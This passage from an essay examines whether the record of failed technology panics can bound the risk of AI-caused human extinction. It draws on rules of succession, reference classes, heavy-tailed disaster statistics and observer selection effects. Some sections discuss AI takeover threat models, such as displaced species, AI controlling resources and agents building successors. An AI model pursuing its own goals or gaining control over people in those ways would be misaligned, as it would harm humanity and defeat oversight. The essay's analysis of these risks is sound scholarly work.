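To derive the rule, let p be the unknown share of feared technologies that end in disaster. Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). The chance that n technologies in a row turn out safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is higher when p is smaller, so a long safe run makes small values of p more believable. The average of all the possible values of p, each weighted by (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1/(n + 2). Adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary safe case to the n real cases, then taking the share of disasters, gives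 the same figure.

Laplace's best-known example was the sunrise, and people have mocked him for it ever since, as Zabell (1989) recounts in *The Rule of Succession*. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, Laplace put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. His rule is for someone who knows only the count of past outcomes, and in his next sentence, which his critics tend to leave out, he said the odds were far better for anyone who understood what governs days and seasons.

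The rule of succession gives a single best estimate. Medical researchers often want an upper limit on a risk instead, and for that they use the rule of three. If something has not happened in n cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about 3/n, because at a rate of 3/n a run of n cases without it would occur only about one time in twenty. A company that gives a new pill to 300 volunteers and sees no bad reactions can rule out only rates above about 1 in 100 at that level of confidence. By the same rule, fifty safe technologies are consistent with a disaster rate as high as 6 per cent.

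The weak point of the rule of succession is its uniform prior. It implies that the first feared technology had an even chance of ending in disaster, which hardly anyone believes. Zabell describes a long line of critics, including the economist John Maynard Keynes, who asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different prior, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. He gave half the probability to the hypothesis that exceptions never happen, and spread the other half evenly over the possible rates of exceptions, as Laplace had done with all of it. After n safe cases, the chance of disaster in the next one falls to 1/(n + 2)².

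| Safe cases so far | Laplace's rule | Haldane's rule | Rule of three (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 0.04% | 6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 3% |

After fifty safe cases, Haldane's estimate is 1/52 of Laplace's only because the two men made different assumptions before seeing any cases. Haldane's prior is reasonable for a possible law of nature. Applied to inventions, it assumes an even chance that no feared technology could ever bring ruin, which is most of what a defender of the argument is trying to show. If that hypothesis has a prior probability of one tenth instead of one half, the estimate after fifty cases rises to 0.3 per cent.

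Suppose someone starts with a low estimate, that 1 in 100 feared technologies is ruinous, and holds it about as firmly as if she had learned it from a hundred cases. Fifty safe outcomes would then lower her estimate only to 1 in 150. Nearly all her confidence that the next feared technology will be safe comes from whatever led her to the first estimate.

This arithmetic limits what the argument from failed panics can show on its own. To justify his estimate of less than 0.01 per cent with Laplace's prior, Yann LeCun would need a record of almost 10,000 safe technologies. With Haldane's prior, 98 would be enough. A defender of the argument who accepted Laplace's prior and counted fifty safe technologies would estimate a risk about five times as high as the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent.

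### Cases that could swap places

Both rules also assume that the cases are exchangeable, which means that nobody knows anything in advance that makes one case more likely than another to turn out badly. Zabell defines this formally in terms of order. If exactly one of four cases will be a disaster, someone who regards them as exchangeable must think the disaster is as likely to come first as last. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that people who think this way are in effect treating the cases as blind draws from an urn with an unknown mixture of balls. The philosopher of science John Norton notes that Laplace assumed something slightly stronger, that the sunrises were independent of one another.

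Without exchangeability, we can't use the calculation to estimate the risk in the next case. Someone who has eaten fifty kinds of supermarket vegetable without falling ill should not conclude that a mushroom she finds in the woods has a 1 in 52 chance of poisoning her, because the supermarket checks what it sells and nobody has checked the mushroom.

Technologies may have become more powerful over time. If only a very powerful invention can cause ruin, a disaster is more likely late in the list than early. A defender of the argument can answer that people have also become better at making things safe, which would make later disasters less likely. Both points may be true, but neither changes the result, because the formula uses only the number of cases. People have to judge which past inventions, if any, are interchangeable with AI before they start counting.

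### Bertrand Russell's chicken

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a well-known warning about relying on a run of safe outcomes in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then one day wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the chicken would have done better with "more refined views" about the uniformity of nature. He was distinguishing the habit of expecting something from having a good reason to expect it.

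Suppose the chicken has had sixty breakfasts. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 62 chance that breakfast won't come tomorrow. The chicken's evidence is accurate, and it isn't cherry-picked, because the chicken has counted every day of its life. More days wouldn't have helped, since a chicken that has had ninety breakfasts is closer to slaughter than one that has had thirty.

The chicken didn't know why the food came. The farmer was fattening it to eat, so the days were not exchangeable, because each meal brought its slaughter nearer. The farmer may also keep a hen for her eggs. After the same sixty breakfasts, she makes the same inference and goes on being right for years. Nobody could tell the two birds apart from the record of their breakfasts, so anyone who compares humanity to the chicken has to explain why our situation is more like the chicken's than the hen's.

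A defender of induction can reply that the story discredits one bad inference, not the method. If the chicken had watched what happened to older birds in the yard, it would have known by induction what was coming. All prediction relies on some similarity between past and future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out David Hume's argument, first published in 1739, which seems to rule out any reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Logic alone can't show that the future will resemble the past, and any appeal to experience already assumes that it will. *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* lists several answers, including the common one that reasoning inductively is part of what it means to be reasonable.

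People who warn about AI can't take Hume's side against induction without undermining their own case. They expect future systems to pursue goals their makers did not intend partly because past systems have done so. The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of induction in general. But the chicken's inference still fails, because its sixty mornings differed in the one way that mattered, which it couldn't see.

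### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. This definition leaves out technologies that destroy only other civilisations. Bostrom notes that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and fight overseas could count as black for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

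If people drew at random, a run of safe draws would be good evidence that the next ball is safe, but much weaker evidence that every ball in the urn is. Zabell credits the philosopher C. D. Broad with the formula for the whole urn, although others had found it before him. If an urn holds N balls and the first n are all safe, then with a uniform prior the chance that every ball is safe is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After 100 safe draws from an urn of 1,100, the next ball has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, but the chance that all the remaining thousand are safe is only 9 per cent. With Haldane's prior, the chance that all the remaining balls are safe is 99 per cent. So after the same hundred draws, two people with different priors could disagree, one nearly sure that the urn contains a black ball and the other nearly sure that it doesn't.

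Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't. That cautious claim fits the arithmetic better than his explanation of the record so far, "We have just been lucky," which assumes that the urn does hold black balls.

Bostrom's main example is a better argument for luck. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed, even if governments had tried to ban glass. In 1933 nobody could have worked out from the history of gunpowder or dynamite whether nuclear bombs would be easy to make.

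Bostrom grants that his metaphor has important limitations, and two of them affect what past draws can prove. First, people don't draw at random. They pursue what seems useful and within their ability, so the simpler and weaker inventions mostly came first. Second, some inventions take a long time to show how harmful they are. One estimate that Bostrom cites gave the United States and the Soviet Union less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War, while John Mueller and others think the danger was always very low. Nuclear weapons still exist, so they may yet prove more harmful than they now appear.

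### The worst case so far

Laplace's rule treats every case as either safe or ruinous, but harms vary in size, and people often reason from the largest one they have seen. If no feared invention has killed more than a certain number of people, they assume that the next one won't kill many more than that. Whether this is sensible depends on how the sizes of harms are distributed.

Of the wars between states since 1823, the median killed 7,900 soldiers in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, 2025). If adult heights varied like that and a typical adult were 1.7 metres tall, the tallest would stand about three and a half kilometres high. Statisticians say that quantities like the size of wars have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common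 than for something like height, and a single one can outweigh all the others put together.

If fifty past wars are exchangeable with the next one, the next has a 1 in 51 chance of being the worst of the 51, however heavy the tail of the distribution. The tail affects how far a new record would exceed the old one. A new tallest man beats the old one by a centimetre or so, but a new worst war could be several times worse than the previous worst.

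In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the writer Nassim Taleb studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. They found an especially heavy tail in the death tolls. The median was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. The standard method implied that the true average was infinite, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than there are. They therefore converted the figures to a scale with no upper limit, fitted a curve to the largest epidemics, and converted the result back, which raised the average to 7 million. On their curve, an epidemic that kills more people than the Black Death has roughly a two in three chance of killing more than twice as many.

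Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same data with a log-normal curve, whose average is always finite. The curve matched the 72 epidemics so well that he could not tell simulated figures from the real ones. He concludes that the evidence for an infinite average is inconclusive, and he seems to be right. But his curve offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on the worst case so far, because it still gives an epidemic deadlier than the Black Death about a 59 per cent chance of killing more than twice as many people as the Black Death did.

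In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected data on 565 conflicts from the first century to 2015 and found that the true average death toll was at least one and a half times the recorded average. They also found that wars killing five million people or more came about 93 years apart on average, with wide variation. Seventy years without such a war is therefore weak evidence for the psychologist Steven Pinker's thesis, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, that the world has become more peaceful.

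The economist Michael Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, replied that Cirillo and Taleb had assumed one unchanging process behind every war since Queen Boudica's revolt against the Romans, found that the data did not contradict it, and concluded that nothing had changed. His example is a coin that is fair for 500 flips and then comes up heads in 35 of the next 50. A test on all 550 flips together would find nothing wrong with it. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, tested for changes and found them around 1910 and 1950, among other dates. But when the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the process behind wars before 1945 could also have produced the wars since, he could not rule it out. By his estimate, as Spagat reports it, the lull since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 150 years before the data could rule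 it out.

Spagat's solution is to consider causes as well as the count. If a losing team hires a new coach and several good players and then starts to win, nobody would predict its next season from past scores alone. Pinker similarly points to falling conscription and the near disappearance of wars of conquest. People arguing about AI can use this kind of evidence too.

Nobody has shown that the harms of inventions follow the same heavy-tailed pattern as wars and epidemics. If they do, the worst invention so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports that researchers have found equally heavy tails in the financial returns on some innovations, so a defender of AI could fairly say that the best inventions so far may understate its benefits too.

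### Acting on a small chance of ruin

If the chance of ruin is 2 per cent, the fear of it is probably wrong. The argument from failed panics claims only that much, and it doesn't follow that people can ignore the fear. Spagat says he would happily stake everything he owns against £100 that no student taller than three metres will walk into his classroom next year, because a student that tall is virtually impossible. He would refuse the same stakes on a bet that no war killing ten million people will break out in the next ten years. He expects he would win that bet too, but a war on that scale is only very unlikely.

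Averages can mislead people about bets that risk total loss. Suppose a game adds 10 per cent to a player's wealth 99 times in 100 and takes all of it the other time. The average gain is almost 9 per cent a round, but after 69 rounds the player has a slightly more than even chance of having lost everything. A society that accepted a 1 per cent chance of extinction with each powerful new technology would face the same odds.

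Even a single gamble is different when it could end in ruin. An insurer can pay for one burnt house out of the premiums on thousands of others, but nobody outside humanity could make good its loss. Cirillo and Taleb therefore favour a limited form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a grave danger before they have proof of it. They would let it guide policy only where a risk is both extreme and able to spread through the whole system, as with a pandemic.

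Pinker objects that worst-case thinking has no natural limit. *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, argues that money and attention are finite and that it is rash "to plan for every improbable catastrophe". He blames this kind of thinking for the Iraq War, whose supporters warned that the smoking gun might be a mushroom cloud.

The rule of succession makes his objection stronger. Suppose a company has launched fifty flavours of crisps and humanity has survived them all. Applied without thought, the rule gives the fifty-first flavour a 1 in 52 chance of causing human extinction. At that level of risk, every government should ban it, which is absurd. The figure comes entirely from the uniform prior, because fifty safe flavours are no reason to think a crisp could end the world.

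The usual reply is that a small probability deserves action only when a specific mechanism supports it. Some makers of the atomic bomb identified such a mechanism during the war. They worried that the heat of the explosion might start a reaction between nitrogen nuclei and burn up the atmosphere. Every earlier explosive had left the air intact, but none had been nearly so hot, so the physicists were right to calculate whether the reaction could keep itself going, even though the fear was mistaken. The 1946 report, which Bostrom quotes, concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but still called for more work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor.

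A specific mechanism is not enough to make a warning credible. Clever people can invent detailed routes to disaster for almost anything, and each extra step makes a story more vivid but less probable. If five independent steps each have an even chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 3 per cent. People who warn about AI also describe a mechanism with several steps, and sceptics dispute those steps. The number of old inventions that turned out safe does not help estimate the odds of any particular step.

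Requiring a specific mechanism would also miss some real dangers, because their mechanisms are unknown when they first appear. Chemists developed CFCs for refrigerators around 1930, partly because the gases were safe to breathe and didn't burn. Nobody described how they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, so people who acted only on specific mechanisms would have raised no objection for more than forty years. A more cautious rule might have caught CFCs, but only by treating every new substance as a possible catastrophe.

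## Past fears of extinction and the choice of comparison class

The usual objection to the argument from failed panics is that printing presses, railways and electric lights could not have killed everyone on earth, so their safe record is poor evidence about a technology that might.

Defenders of the argument can best reply by dropping coffee and railways from the sample and keeping only predictions that a technology would end civilisation or the human race. Since the First World War, well-informed people have believed this of one technology after another, and humanity has survived them all. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, compiled the fullest list of these predictions in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026.

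### A century of predicted collapse

Landau-Taylor begins by asking when ordinary people started to expect technology to destroy civilisation. Earlier Christian movements expected the world to end with the return of Christ, and a perfect society to follow. The Industrial Revolution did not set off fears of technology destroying civilisation either. Benjamin Franklin saw the first hot-air balloons, realised that air power would transform war, and hoped this would convince kings that war was foolish. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that industry would collapse when the coal ran out, but the public took little notice.

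In Landau-Taylor's account, the popular fear appeared abruptly after 1918. Many Europeans had believed that they were progressing beyond great wars, and then machine guns killed men by the hundred. They reasoned, correctly, that future weapons would be worse, and many concluded that the next war would end civilisation. The starting date may be a little too precise, since bombing from airships had already brought down civilisation in H. G. Wells's 1908 novel *The War in the Air*. But Landau-Taylor can fairly answer that the novel's popularity doesn't show that the public shared its fear.

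Landau-Taylor then turns to later predictions. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly by air attack. Bombers did burn Dresden and Tokyo in the Second World War, but Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more people about a decade after the war than before it. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, a similar share to the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets.

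In 1950 Leo Szilard publicised the idea of a "cobalt bomb", which would spread radiation that stayed lethal for years, and people came to fear that a nuclear war would poison the whole planet. Landau-Taylor replies that weather spreads fallout too unevenly for that, and that nobody ever built such a bomb. In the 1980s the fear changed to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would rise above the rain, block the sun for years and starve billions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had already predicted mass famine from overpopulation, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) had warned that industry would run out of raw materials or poison the world with its waste. Landau-Taylor answers that food, metals and fuel are all more abundant now than they were then. He adds global warming to these fears, and expects it to cause moderate problems at worst, far short of making the planet uninhabitable.

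He finds much the same pattern each time. Intellectuals start with a careful claim that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some then rely on weaker assumptions, which the more scrupulous spell out, to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and film-makers repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually though no one has refuted the original claim.

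Landau-Taylor thinks that AI is going through the same stages. He points out that the title of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* led readers to expect an apocalypse in 2027, and that *AI 2027* then added a note explaining that this was only its writers' most likely year for human-level AI. Their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of those who expect AI to exterminate humanity, avoids giving dates. Landau-Taylor complains that people who speak only of possibilities are never publicly proved wrong. He also gives no weight to surveys of AI researchers, since he sees no reason to think that many guesses about an unprecedented event contain any knowledge of it.

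### Two of the predictions, checked

Ehrlich hedged much less. On the opening page of *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that the battle to feed humanity was lost. He predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" despite any emergency programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia killed several million people that decade, but the world death rate fell, and the population grew from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 4.4 billion in 1980.

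New varieties of wheat and rice made much of the difference. Indian farmers harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and about 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, since he had said that no such programme could work. His admirers could still call it a warning that people heeded, because fear of famine was one reason the new seeds were funded. Ehrlich had also praised a plan to stop sending food to countries that its inventors thought beyond saving, including India.

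Critics sometimes unfairly quote the imaginary futures in *The Population Bomb* as predictions, although Ehrlich said they would not come true as written. He did predict, without that caveat, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he was wrong. But this was not a forecast of extinction, because about three billion people would still have been alive.

In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, Carl Sagan, Richard Turco and others who had developed the theory of nuclear winter warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might climb high enough to chill a large part of the earth. Sagan feared for the harvests of southern Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells, and the last one burned until November. Near the fires it was dark at noon and the temperature dropped by several degrees. But Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew instruments through the smoke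 and found that it stayed within about six kilometres of the ground, where rain could wash it out. The smoke did not harm Asia's harvests, and Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

Other scientists made an accurate forecast. In May 1991, with hundreds of wells still burning, a team from the British Meteorological Office predicted in *Nature* that the effects would be severe around the Gulf and slight elsewhere. Someone who assumed that all predictions of doom are false would also have been right about Asia, but would have had nothing useful to tell the people living under the smoke.

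The Kuwaiti fires, which Landau-Taylor cites against nuclear winter, are only weak evidence against it, because oil wells burning in a desert differ from a burning city. His other example, smoke from Canadian wildfires that reached the stratosphere (the layer of air above the weather) in 2017, is more awkward for him. He says the smoke cleared much faster than the models predicted. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that it lasted 40 per cent less time than in a standard model. But they also found that sunlight had heated the soot and lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres, and that satellites could still detect it after eight months. The scientists who predicted nuclear winter seem to have been right that smoke can rise this way, but to have overestimated how long it stays up.

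### How many of the failures count

Two of the five predictions on Landau-Taylor's main list clearly failed. Baldwin's war took place and Ehrlich's decade passed, so both predictions were fairly tested. The other three are harder to judge.

The warnings about fallout and nuclear winter concerned what a nuclear war would do, and nobody has fought one on that scale. If a fire officer says that a theatre's locked exits would trap hundreds of people in a fire, forty years without a fire don't prove her wrong. Scientists can still check parts of such a forecast, and Landau-Taylor's point about uneven fallout is a good reason to doubt that a cobalt bomb could have killed everyone. But that argument rests on physics and would be just as strong if no other prediction had ever failed.

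Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for both sides. No country has used one in war since 1945, but that could be explained equally well by a small danger, careful restraint or luck.

*The Limits to Growth* raises two problems for Landau-Taylor's argument. It predicted that if the trends of 1972 continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, that is, by 2072. Metals have become cheaper and more plentiful, which is evidence against this, but the deadline hasn't passed. *The Limits to Growth* also warned about pollution, and Landau-Taylor's own account shows people averting that harm. He says that the normal operation of industry solved the problem, but then explains that most wealthy countries made filters and waste treatment compulsory during the 1970s. He also includes CFCs among the pollution that industry cleaned up, although it took the Montreal Protocol to phase them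 out.

So the list of five failures shrinks to two, neither of which was a prediction of human extinction. Narrowing the sample answers the objection about coffee and railways, but two cases are too few to support much of an induction.

A missed date does not show that the danger was imaginary. In 1985 American seismologists forecast with 95 per cent confidence that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, California, before 1993. No such earthquake came until September 2004. The forecasters were wrong about the date, but anyone who had concluded in 1994 that the fault was harmless would also have been wrong.

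Landau-Taylor draws a more modest conclusion than some of those who use his examples. He thinks that industrial technology may destroy civilisation one day, and that people were right after 1918 to say that its destructive power keeps growing. That growth does not show whether the danger is five years away or five hundred, so he wants readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He uses the history to warn that a weak argument for a technological apocalypse can spread widely because so many people want to believe in one, and he asks readers to accept only an argument that covers every step.

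This is good advice, and it applies to his own view of AI. He writes that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to ending civilisation, but gives almost no technical argument for this. Vincent Conitzer, looking at the same year's systems, thought self-improving AI had become plausible. We can't tell which of them is right by counting past doomsdays that failed to arrive.

### One case, many classes

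Even a long and accurate list of failed doomsdays would not explain why AI should be compared with them. This is the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different base rate in each, and the rates don't show which class to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid to get in, so a spectator named Alfred has a 99 per cent chance of being a gatecrasher. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten scouts there paid, which makes the chance 10 per cent. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians paid, which makes it 33 per cent. Nobody else is both a scout and a Canadian, so there is no narrower group to consult.

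In this case, we can work out from the numbers that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. Anyone who had considered only the scouts or only the Canadians would have missed this.

Many philosophers used to treat the reference class problem as a flaw in one theory, which defines a probability as how often something happens. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the rival theories face versions of it, including some that define a probability as a person's degree of confidence. He thought part of the puzzle would disappear if people accepted that every probability is relative to some condition, such as "given that he is a scout", though they would still have to decide which condition to use.

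The estimated risk from AI depends greatly on the choice of comparison class. For three classes of technology, the table uses the formula 1/(2n + 2), a close relative of Laplace's rule. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used it in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) to estimate the risk from a new technology when n earlier ones have caused no extinction. For the fourth class, the table gives the share of large-animal genera (groups of closely related species) that died out.

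| Comparison class | Cases | Chance of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All new technologies | 10,000, as a rough guess | 0.005% |
| Feared technologies | 50, as assumed earlier | 1% |
| Technologies predicted to end civilisation | The 5 on Landau-Taylor's main list | 8% |
| Less capable species displaced by a more capable one | Genera of large animals after humans arrived | 67% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. The first three figures differ only because the lists have different lengths, and a short list leaves the estimate close to the formula's starting value of 50%. The sample that was meant to strengthen the argument from failed panics gives a more worrying figure than the one it replaced.

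Freitas-Groff's estimate also depended on how he counted cases within a single class. He picked out the inventions on a historical timeline for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction. Counting every invention separately, he got a risk of 0.6 per cent over fifty years. Counting only distinct kinds of invention, he got 5 per cent. He regards these figures as closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because they leave out everything else people know, including how long humans have survived.

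People who worry about AI tend to prefer the fourth class. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014), observing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Gorillas are stronger, but humans are smarter, and a machine that is smarter still might put humans in the gorillas' position. Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight. He reasons that if very capable agents generally protect themselves and gather resources, as people who warn about AI argue, the history of intelligent animals should show it.

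The history is less clear than the gorilla comparison suggests. Half of large animal species died out after humans reached their lands, though scientists still dispute how much a changing climate contributed. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinction caused by the other seven. The average share of species lost therefore falls from 50 per cent for humans alone to about 6 per cent across the great apes, and to about 0.1 per cent across all 450 or so species of primate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

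Someone who picks humans as the comparison already knows how that case turned out, which is the same fault as compiling a list of panics from warnings that failed. People worried about AI can reply that general intelligence is what matters, and that other apes don't belong in the class because only humans have it. That may be right, but it is a claim about what causes extinctions, and counting species doesn't establish it. The human case also differs from AI because people design AI systems and can test them before release, while mammoths couldn't influence what humans were like.

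Displacement also does not usually lead to extinction. Gorillas, for example, have survived on land that people let them keep. Freitas-Groff combined his comparison classes in various ways and estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI would come to control were much higher, from 5 to 60 per cent.

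### What could justify a choice

A common rule is to use the most specific class for which there are data. *On the preference for more specific reference classes* (Thorn 2017) defends this rule, which a life insurer follows when it looks at sixty-year-old smokers rather than everyone aged sixty. By this rule, feared technologies are a better comparison class for AI than technologies in general, and technologies predicted to end civilisation are better still. But the rule can't be used to choose between technologies predicted to end civilisation and displaced species, because neither group contains the other. Narrowing the class as far as possible also leaves only AI itself, and no data.

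Roth and Tolbert found a way round the problem for people who make many predictions. If two models disagree about which patients will return to hospital, the hospital can check what happened to the patients they disagreed about, and will find that at least one model was wrong. Repeating this narrows the disagreement. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the method doesn't help with a single prediction, and humanity will develop AI more capable than itself only once.

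*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that a probability is the prediction of some model and that the reference class problem is not really a problem. Two mortality tables can give the same man different chances of dying this year without either containing an error. This view is philosophically attractive, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI still has to choose which model to act on.

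Comparing two cases is useful if they share whatever causes the outcome. Sceptics group AI with other inventions because people build it, sell it and switch it off. People worried about extinction group it with new species because they expect it to pursue goals of its own. To choose between these comparisons, people have to examine what AI systems do and are likely to do next, which they had hoped to avoid by using a base rate. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) similarly traces the debate over whether AI will transform society at all largely to different beliefs about how technology has developed, a disagreement that technical knowledge of AI does little to resolve. One of its examples is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that by 2025 technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity".

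### The outside view

Some writers think that comparing classes is still better than reasoning about the details. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members expected to finish in about two years. Then one of them, a curriculum expert, recalled that around 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken at least seven years. In the end it took them eight. Kahneman called an estimate built from the plan and its obstacles the inside view, and one taken from the record of similar cases the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how planners turned the outside view into a method. They choose a class of past projects, find the spread of results, and place the new project within it, without trying to foresee specific problems.

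The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to AI in 2008, in *Outside View of Singularity*. He argued that people who write about the singularity, a sudden leap in the pace of change, imagine the details and forget how fast errors build up in a long chain of reasoning. He looked instead at earlier leaps, which he took to be the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each followed by much faster growth. He estimated that if the pattern held, the world economy would double every week or two after the next leap, so taking the outside view does not always lead to a reassuring forecast.

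Yudkowsky, who had debated AI with Hanson at length in exchanges later collected as a book, replied in early 2010 with *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He described a commenter called taw who had dismissed the singularity on the grounds that it belonged with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson's reference class implied explosive growth, while taw's implied no change. Yudkowsky could have added a third class, the origins of life and of human design, and concluded that anyone expecting business as usual would look foolish. He called this "reference class tennis" and said that people would find out which class was right only after the event.

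Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for homework. Students who planned to finish an essay ten days early typically finished one day early, and had done the same the last time. Because each essay is much like the last, the best forecast uses their past record and ignores their plans. Hanson had only four leaps to compare, they are very unlike one another, and AI that improves itself may be unlike all of them. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and settle for vague predictions.

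Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as opposite ends of a scale of how well experience has tested the ideas they use. "The economy grows" is a well-tested idea, while he thought "intelligence" and "self-improvement" had been tested much less as tools for prediction. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end discussions, but maintained that the post about the singularity had done so.

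Yudkowsky's argument about the barrel is the stronger one. His condition is close to exchangeability, and nobody has shown that AI meets it. But his objection also removes the support that the origin of life or the fate of the gorillas might give his own side. That leaves him with a causal argument that has several untested steps, and Hanson is right that such arguments often go wrong. Freitas-Groff responds to the tennis problem by treating base rates as a starting point. He says that even when people can't agree on a comparison class, they can see which one a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

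Hanson returned to the subject in *AI Risk, Again* in March 2023, soon after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He still expected a leap to an economy dominated by AI, probably within a few centuries, with output doubling every few months. But he doubted that one small company's system could suddenly grow powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. Innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy, and in the three biggest exceptions, human evolution, farming and industry, large parts of the world grew together. He also wrote that bursts of fear about automation had come roughly every thirty years since the 1930s, each set off by impressive new machines that people wrongly expected to take over all human work soon.

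Part of his case was that chatbots were nothing like the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared, which was fair in early 2023. Companies now sell AI agents and use them to help build their successors, so anyone making that claim today would need new arguments for it. His doubts about a sudden takeover by one company don't depend on the claim, but they don't cover every route to disaster, since large parts of the world could hand over control to AI together.

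According to AI Impacts, Hanson also worries that if many people warn about AI long before the danger is acute, the public will come to see such warnings as scaremongering and ignore the ones that matter. Landau-Taylor's history makes this plausible, since in his account the public loses interest after a few predicted dates prove wrong, whether or not anyone has answered the underlying argument.

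## Whether a record that only survivors can read understates deadly events

No list of past disasters can include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that the past looks safer than it was, so counting past disasters underestimates deadly risks. They developed this argument for natural dangers such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, which leave traces that geologists can date.

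An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The usual illustration is a net with six-inch holes. If Sarah fishes in a pond with this net, she catches only fish longer than six inches. She can learn almost nothing about the small fish from her catch, since they would have slipped through however many there were. In an observation selection effect, the observers' own survival acts as the net. This differs from the bias in lists of foolish panics, which compilers could have avoided by choosing their cases fairly.

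### The case for a shadow

The worry came partly from physics. Around 2000, some people feared that collisions in a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, might destroy the planet. In one scenario, called vacuum decay, empty space is not in its most stable state. A violent enough collision tips one spot into that state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying whatever it reaches. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause such collisions all the time. The Earth has survived them for more than four billion years.

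Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival gives "a false sense of security", because observers will always find themselves on a surviving planet, however often planets are destroyed. In their view, our being alive doesn't seem to rule out that vacuum decay typically sterilises a region like ours every 10,000 years and that the Earth has been extremely lucky.

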